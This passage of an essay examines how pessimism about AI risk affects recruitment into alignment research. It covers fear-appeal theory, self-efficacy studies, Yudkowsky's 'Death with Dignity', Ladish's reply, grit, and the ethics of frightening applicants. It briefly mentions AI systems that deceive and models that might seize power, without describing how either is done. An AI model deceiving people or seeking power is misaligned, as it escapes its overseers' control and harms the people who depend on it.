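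Rejection can also lower self-efficacy in people who have no good reason to doubt themselves. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), by someone who had received several rejections, describes them as extremely discouraging and a possible reason for dropping out of AI safety altogether. The writer compared rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, although many applicants would already have heard of it or taken its courses. Many organisations sent the same letter to people who had narrowly missed a place and those with no realistic chance.

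A rejection from a programme that accepts 4.3% of applicants is very weak evidence about ability. Suppose the top 10% of applicants could all do the work well, and the programme chose only from among them. It would still reject 57% of its capable applicants. A newcomer who takes one rejection as proof that she isn't good enough is therefore mistaken. If she gives up after several rejections, she is leaving because of them, not because of the danger of AI.

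### Pessimists who stay

Some people work in alignment research despite believing the field is failing. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio, which also does alignment research, recruited them through posts on two online forums, so the response rate is unknown. It donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

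This is weak evidence against the idea that pessimism keeps people out, because thinking the field is off track is not the same as having low response efficacy. A researcher may expect alignment research to fail and still believe that it improves the odds. She may also think that the field is failing because it neglects her approach, which would make her contribution matter more. Many respondents thought that current research left plausible approaches unexplored. AE Studio agrees, and it has an interest in the finding because it pursues neglected approaches.

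We also don't know when the respondents became pessimistic. People who joined with hope and lost it three years later aren't evidence of what newcomers do when they have no hope to begin with. About 60% of the sample had been involved in the field for less than two years, so comparing them with longer-standing members might offer some evidence, though the longer-standing group would be missing the pessimists who left.

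The researchers were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before human-level AI than they predicted their colleagues would be. If researchers overestimate how pessimistic their field is, outsiders who form their views from what researchers say probably do too, and might stay away as a result.

Alignment researchers also scored higher than the general public on neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions. This may be because alarming messages attract people who worry easily instead of driving them off, or because working on human extinction every day makes people more anxious. People who volunteer for long personality surveys may also differ from their colleagues. The respondents who led alignment organisations, perhaps 20 people, tended to be much more optimistic by temperament than the others. Optimists may be more willing to start organisations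 or better at keeping them going.

Not everyone who enters the field is frightened. In the discussion of Kidd's post, one critic claimed that half the participants in the MATS programme couldn't really explain by the end why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Someone who had taken part in two cohorts, some years apart, agreed that a few fellows seemed never to have thought much about this but believed that most were very concerned. This participant had polled fellows about Yudkowsky's latest book, and a significant minority seemed to have preordered it.

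If the critic is even partly right, many applicants come for the research experience and the chance of a job at a leading AI company. PMT and the EPPM explain little about these applicants because they aren't responding to a threat. Growth in their applications isn't evidence that frightened people are willing to enter, and it could hide a fall in the number who do.

### People who turned away silently

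People who enter a field can't show how many others it lost. Suppose 1,000 capable people hear the case for alignment research. Compare two possible worlds:

| | World where hopelessness deters people | World where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People who think the research is hopeless | 400 | 143 |
| Share of them who enter | 1% | 2.8% |
| Other people | 600 | 857 |
| Share of them who enter | 4% | 2.8% |
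| Entrants who think the research is hopeless | 4 | 4 |
| Other entrants | 24 | 24 |

In both worlds, a survey of the 28 entrants would find that one in seven thinks the research is hopeless. In the first world, people who think this are a quarter as likely to enter as everyone else. In the second, they are just as likely to enter, but there are fewer of them. Distinguishing the two worlds would require information about the people who stayed out.

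Almost every source in this area leaves out newcomers who stayed away. AE Studio counted only people with current grant funding as alignment researchers, which excluded anyone who had quit. It also recruited on forums where people discuss AI risk constantly, which someone avoiding the subject would have stopped visiting. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes an 80,000 Hours survey that asked employers which qualities were hardest to find in applicants, but employers can't say much about people who never applied.

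Surveys of the field's leaders sample an even narrower group. One reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a cluster of views, and guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk from AI.

Testimony has the same gap. The people whose departures we know about thought the problem was nearly solved, needed an income or left to build more capable AI. None of them left because they were frightened and saw no remedy. Such departures may be rare, but they are also less likely to be reported, because people who can't bear the subject have less reason to write about it than people who changed their minds and have an argument to publish. One reader did announce in 2022 that Yudkowsky's post had ended their willingness to take the problem seriously, and others probably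 reacted the same way without saying so.

The evidence supports a shortage of jobs and mentors as a barrier for people who want to enter the field, because they report it and the figures are consistent with their reports. It can't show whether hopelessness is a larger barrier for people who no longer want to enter. Both explanations can be true. More jobs would help the first group but might do nothing for the second.

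### If AI systems will do the research first

A newcomer may also be discouraged because she expects AI systems to be doing alignment research by the time she is ready to. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Under the heading *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, he reports that their organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to put more value on "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and judge how to pursue them.

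The interviewees thought AI tools helped experienced engineers more than beginners. Experienced engineers notice and correct the AI's bad program designs, while juniors often accept them and end up with code that somebody has to rewrite. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* likewise concludes that the field will probably need fewer and fewer junior researchers.

These are employers' impressions, and employers can be wrong about how their own jobs will change. A reader who asked how well MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked, though the report's broad categories of researcher still seemed sound. The interviews are also about a year old, and AI systems have improved since. A newcomer in late 2026 might reasonably expect the change to come sooner than the interviewees did.

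A newcomer who expects automation may believe that alignment research will work and that she could learn to do it, but still think that her own contribution won't matter. This differs from the usual loss of response efficacy, in which she doubts that the research will work. Her self-efficacy could even rise, since AI tools might help her reproduce a machine-learning paper in much less time.

Her fear could ease or persist. If she expects AI systems to do alignment research well, the danger looks smaller and, like Garriga-Alonso, she could leave the problem to others with a clear conscience. If she expects them to do it badly, or thinks that nobody will be able to check their work, the danger remains and she has lost her own way of helping. The EPPM predicts fear control only in the second case. A survey that asked whether AI will replace alignment researchers would not distinguish the two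 cases.

For someone who still wants to help, automation is mainly a reason to train for less time. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI systems take over the work she would do. If she trains for one year, she can expect four years of useful work before that happens. If she trains for five years, as she might for a PhD, she can expect about 1.6. The longer training would have to make her almost two and a half times as productive as the shorter training for her to accomplish as much.

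That might be possible, because employers expect to need research taste, which people usually develop slowly. The result also depends heavily on the 20% annual rate, and nobody knows the true rate. At 5% a year, one year of training leaves 19 expected years of useful work and five years leaves about 15.5, so the PhD would need to make her only about 23% more productive.

Newcomers who respond by looking for a shorter route are trying to control the danger. Skye Gunasekaran, who was questioning her plans for a PhD, may be one of them. The heading of Teichman's findings is a question about where juniors can gain experience at organisations with more capacity to train them, and someone who had given up wouldn't need to ask it.

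A student can also use automation as an excuse after accepting a better-paid job. One way to check is to tell her that organisations still want people who can choose research questions, and ask whether that changes her plans. If she was really worried about automation, she should at least want to know what the work involves.

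## Should recruiters try to raise people's sense that the work can succeed?

Fear appeals work better when they include a message that the recommended action is effective, and in the Oxford experiment a hopeful article about AI produced at least as much support for regulation as a fearful one. A recruiter might therefore spend less of her talk on extinction and more on reasons to think alignment research can succeed. Some people in the field object that anyone who needs such reasons to work will start believing things because they are encouraging. Others think the research has a fair chance of succeeding, and if they are right, a hopeful talk would be accurate.

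### Supplying evidence of success

Bandura thought that people judge what they can do from four things: their own successes and failures, watching similar people succeed or fail, what others tell them, and bodily signs such as a racing heart. He thought the strongest influence was a person's own successes, which he called mastery experiences.

In 1977 he and two colleagues tested this on adults with a severe fear of snakes. Some handled a snake in gradual steps with a therapist's help, some watched the therapist do it, and some got no treatment. Those who had handled the snake themselves became the most confident.

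Bandura and Dale Schunk (1981) worked with 40 children who were far behind in arithmetic and had little interest in it. The children taught themselves subtraction from a workbook over seven sessions. Those with a goal of about six pages per session learned more and felt more capable than those with the goal of finishing all 42 pages by the end. The distant goal worked no better than having no goal.

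A well-defined first project in alignment, such as reproducing a published experiment, might raise newcomers' sense that they can succeed, but nobody appears to have randomly assigned newcomers to such a project and compared them with newcomers who only heard encouragement. Results outside the laboratory have been less impressive than those inside it. In 2010, Stefanie Ashford and two colleagues combined 27 studies of programmes to get people exercising and found that the programmes raised self-efficacy by only d = 0.16 on average. Programmes that built up the difficulty in steps raised it less than the others.

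Mastery experiences mostly raise self-efficacy, so they would do little for the mathematician, whose doubts are about response efficacy. She needs evidence about the field, such as problems it has already solved. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, offered some in a list of reasons for hope, where he said that MIRI had solved a surprising number of problems that other researchers had called impossible even in principle.

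How much a solved problem should encourage a beginner depends on why somebody chose it. Yudkowsky complains of "easy irrelevant fake problems" that give an illusion of progress. A recruiter looking for good first projects will favour problems that a beginner can finish in a few weeks, and those may well be the ones that matter least.

Recruiters face a similar difficulty with the good behaviour of current AI models. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a post sympathetic to growing optimism, attributes most of its writer's trust in current models to their inability to seize power even if they tried. A recruiter who presented the models' good behaviour as proof that alignment works would be claiming more than the post does.

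### Yudkowsky's objection to needing hope

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky objects to people who can work only if they believe that their plan will succeed. Such a person has a clever scheme that probably won't work, but she reasons that everyone will die if it fails, so she may as well act as though it will succeed. Yudkowsky doesn't object to true reports of progress.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who assume away one unwelcome fact usually go on to assume away others for the same reason. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, after four of them the person is planning for a situation with a probability of 0.16%. He says that this kind of argument, if it worked at all, would justify only one such assumption.

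He also thinks the resulting schemes do harm, because they take people and money away from efforts that could exploit unexpected good luck. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because some people kept an accurate view of a bad situation and were ready when something turned out easier than expected.

Yudkowsky instead proposes a goal that people can pursue even when success is very unlikely. They would measure their work by how much it raises the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. He calls this gain dignity. Each doubling of the odds counts as one point, whatever the odds were before.

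| Chance of survival at the start | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points | Points of dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 |

The log odds of survival rise whenever the chance of survival does, so someone choosing between two alignment projects would pick the same one by either measure. The measure affects only how large the achievement seems, since a gain of 0.1 percentage points can look like nothing when described that way but meaningful when described as one point of dignity.

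Pursuing dignity can therefore give people a sense of efficacy, though Yudkowsky doesn't describe it that way. He tells readers not to invest emotionally in survival, which is unlikely, and to focus on dignity because they can obtain it. Alignment research may be very likely to improve the odds of survival a little, even if it has little chance of preventing a catastrophe. Bandura and Schunk similarly gave children a goal of six pages per session instead of 42 pages overall.

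*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* treats the goal as a workaround for people's tendency to be paralysed by poor odds. It says that ideally people would change their psychology so that poor odds no longer had this effect, but that history suggests such a change is really hard.

It isn't clear that a new goal would keep a frightened person working. Witte's questionnaire measures how strongly people believe that the recommended action prevents the danger, and a reader who accepted Yudkowsky's view would still give a very low rating. The EPPM would predict fear control even if she expected to earn many points of dignity. If the goal does keep frightened people working, the questionnaire measures the wrong kind of efficacy.

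### Does the wording matter?

Jeffrey Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* as a reply to Yudkowsky. He assumes for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He disagrees only about which state of mind helps people do that.

Ladish's model is the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards could still win the game, her "outs", and play as if one of them might come. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity", with better associations. Yudkowsky's phrase makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, while "playing" suggests someone careful and engaged. He says he can accept grim probabilities and still look forward to a wonderful future,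 which gets him up in the morning.

Ladish admits that his version could tempt people into the comfortable assumptions that Yudkowsky warns against. He answers that a successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that a person can sensibly work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen. For example, a researcher might develop a test for deception in AI systems even though she doubts that companies would act on the results. If humanity can't survive unless companies do, she loses nothing by assuming that they will, but if it could survive some other way, the assumption may lead her to neglect a better project.

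A commenter pointed out that a Magic: The Gathering player knows every card in her deck, while nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Without such a list, people may do better by improving the general situation than by betting on one way to survive.

This disagreement is about psychology, and experimenters could investigate it, though nobody seems to have done so. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues suggested that people try both attitudes and keep whichever works for them. That is sensible if they can tell which one works, but someone whose hopeful attitude has distorted her judgement will probably think it is working very well.

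### Demanding more evidence before giving up

The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in *Grit* (*Ethics*, 2019) that a person can sometimes reasonably be more hopeful about her own project than an outsider would be. They observe that people often quit difficult projects because they stop believing that more effort will bring success. Perseverance therefore requires some resilience in a person's beliefs as well as willpower.

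On their account, a gritty person needs more evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her expectation of success. They think this can be rational because the same evidence often permits more than one reasonable conclusion, and a person may adopt the way of weighing it that helps her persevere. But she may not ignore the evidence or cultivate illusions about her abilities.

Suppose a researcher gave her approach a 20% chance of working, and three projects based on it have failed. An outsider now puts the chance at 5%. If reasonable estimates range from 4% to 10%, Morton and Paul would allow her to lower her estimate only to 10%, but not to keep it at 20%. Yudkowsky is stricter and advises people to let only what is true influence their beliefs. The disagreement matters most where evidence is thin, and there is very little evidence about alignment.

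Even so, grit gives a recruiter little help. The researcher may demand more evidence because she has already committed to the project, whereas a prospective alignment researcher hasn't. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the related objection that Morton and Paul need to explain how the way a person may judge the evidence before she commits to a goal fits with the way she may judge it afterwards. Otherwise, the mathematician could join an institute because of one estimate of its prospects and stay because of a different one, without having learned anything.

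*Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) avoids this problem by explaining hope by what people attend to and how much risk they accept. A hopeful person gives more weight to the chance that her choice will go very well than to the near certainty that another would go fairly well, but she needn't overestimate that chance. Ladish seems to have this kind of hope, and a recruiter can encourage it by describing what success would be like, without changing a candidate's estimate of how likely it is.

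### How good are the odds?

Some of the argument over pessimism is about AI itself. *Success without dignity* disputes Yudkowsky's starting point. It argues that events could go many different ways, that people's actions can make a noticeable difference, and that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation. Someone who accepts this can value their work by how many percentage points it adds to the chance of success, and doesn't need points of dignity.

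Bensinger largely agreed with Yudkowsky. He wrote in December 2021, four months before the post about dignity, because he had seen readers turn "the situation looks very dire" into "let's give up on alignment". He said people tend to classify problems as easy or impossible, and he worried that a list of hopeful points would only move them from "impossible" to "easy". His own list dated from 2018 and included the arguments that a single solution would make ten thousand failed attempts irrelevant, while nobody can easily prove that no solution exists, and that a problem can feel hopeless merely because nobody has explored it much.

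At least one of Bensinger's reasons is now weaker. He had trusted MIRI's researchers partly because he thought they would drop the work if its chances seemed too low, and in 2024 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. He had already said in 2021 that he had become somewhat more pessimistic since writing the list.

Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace made a similar case on the Effective Altruism Forum. They accepted estimates of the chance of catastrophe as high as 95% and objected only to certainty. They noted that Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away just two years before he and his brother achieved it, and argued that researchers who think alignment is decades away might be just as close. Yudkowsky had used the same story to argue that dangerous AI might arrive sooner than experts expected.

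The story shows that a breakthrough can surprise the people working on it. It doesn't show that one is near, because people rarely tell stories about inventors who correctly predicted a fifty-year wait.

Woods and Ace also argued that slow progress was unsurprising when only about 150 people worked on the problem full-time. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues instead that Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they worked very hard for many years to find solutions and found none.

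Both sides can be reasonable, because a failed search is weak evidence unless the search was likely to succeed if a solution existed. Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that alignment is solvable in time. If MIRI's researchers had an 80% chance of finding a solution that existed, their failure lowers that 50% to about 17%. If they had a 10% chance, their failure lowers it only to about 47%.

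A critic in the discussion doubted that more people would help. Experienced researchers had told him that the flood of newcomers made their working environment worse, and he expected 10,000 people with confused ideas to pursue measures that had little to do with progress. Woods replied that more people would mean more research agendas and a better chance that one was right. If the critic is right, a recruiter can't truthfully tell an average applicant that the field needs them, even if alignment is solvable.

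### What a recruiter can honestly say

Yudkowsky's argument for honesty applies whatever the odds of success. He thinks that people who lie to keep others calm make their own words worthless, and that those who might save the situation would then be unable to coordinate. He grants that some people would be happier and more productive if they believed there was plenty of time. In 2024, MIRI similarly called candid communication a good default for bringing its views into public debate.

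Recruiters are more likely to mislead by selecting evidence than by lying outright. A talk that covers five successful experiments and no failures may mislead without containing a false statement. Bensinger warned readers that his own list was "blatantly filtered evidence" and said that he hadn't tried to balance it. A recruiter could give a similar warning by stating her overall estimate of the field's chances along with its successes. She might say that the field has learned to detect some kinds of deception in AI systems and that she still gives it one chance in five of succeeding.

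Inflated hope can also send people to the wrong work. According to *How hard a problem is alignment?*, clear evidence that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme would justify a dramatic increase in research funding, while clear evidence that it is impossible would make a pause in AI development the only rational course. A recruiter who overstates the prospects of research might therefore draw people into it when they are needed more in a campaign for a pause.

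Efficacy messages don't always risk deceiving people. A programme that helps a newcomer finish a real project raises her self-efficacy by showing her what she can do, without claiming anything about humanity's chances. Yudkowsky could object that the project was useless, but not that anyone had deceived her.

### Do blunt messages select the right people?

A recruiter might defend a bleak talk by arguing that it discourages people who would have left anyway. Alignment research involves years of uncertainty, and someone who can't bear one pessimistic talk may not last. On this view, it is kinder and less wasteful if she drops out before giving up another job.

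Researchers have tested a milder version of this idea with realistic job previews, in which employers tell applicants about both the good and bad parts of a job. Jean Phillips combined 40 studies in 1998 and found that people who received a preview were slightly less likely to quit. David Earnest and two colleagues concluded in 2011 that previews worked largely by making the employer seem honest. That supports candour about alignment jobs, but telling applicants that the work will probably fail and everyone will die is very different from warning them about night shifts.

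Whether bluntness is worth losing some applicants depends on how many places there are. Suppose a blunt talk leaves 40 capable applicants, 70% of whom would still be in the field after five years, and a gentler one leaves 60, 50% of whom would. If there is room for everybody, the blunt talk produces 28 researchers who stay and the gentler one 30. If there are only ten places, the blunt talk produces seven and the gentler one five. Since most programmes are heavily oversubscribed, the argument for using bluntness to select people who will stay looks stronger for them than for a field that is short of people.

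The calculation assumes that the 20 extra people whom the blunt talk drives away are no better than those who remain, but they might be. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that a brother they greatly respected had decided to ignore AI risk because he thought Yudkowsky seemed alarmist and his followers seemed like a cult. Nothing in this account suggests that the brother was too fragile for research. He was reacting to the speaker, and a calmer speaker with the same opinion of the odds might have kept his attention.

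Bluntness also brings people in. Besides the commenter whom the 2022 post "finally convinced", another wrote that it had made them decide not to leave alignment to the experts. A recruiter who thinks pessimism selects for persistence would need to know whether such people are still working on alignment, and nobody seems to have checked.

### What recruiters owe the people they frighten

In *Fear Appeals in Social Marketing* (2004), Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb questioned the use of fear in health campaigns on ethical as well as practical grounds. They worried that campaigns could leave the people most at risk chronically anxious and make others complacent. They also thought fear could widen inequality, because better-off people find it easier to follow the advice.

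Campaigners can reply that the person they frighten is usually the person they help. A smoker may suffer a bad week but gain ten years of life. A recruiter for alignment research can't say this so easily, because her recruits would barely change their own chances of survival. Most of the people she frightens also won't get the chance to help. If 1,000 students hear her talk, 100 apply and 4% of those get a place, she has recruited four people and worried up to 996 others.

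The inequality that Hastings and colleagues describe would also appear in recruitment. Students with savings can spend an unpaid summer learning machine learning, while others may be left with the same fear and no way to act on it.

Recruiters still shouldn't hide the danger. Adults generally have an interest in knowing about serious risks, even ones they can't do much about, and keeping quiet to protect them is paternalistic. Recruiters may also cause less fear than they did in 2022, because most of their audience has already heard the warnings. But people who already know the danger have little need to hear it described at length again, so the need to inform them can't justify causing much more distress.

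Hastings and colleagues suggested positive messages and humour as alternatives to fear, but neither would explain why anyone should leave a good job for alignment research. A recruiter who has explained that can then do better by telling people how few applicants get places, describing useful work that doesn't require a fellowship, and staying to talk to anyone who is upset. In 2022, one tearful reader asked for guidance on coping, which would be as useful to people who never apply as to those who do.
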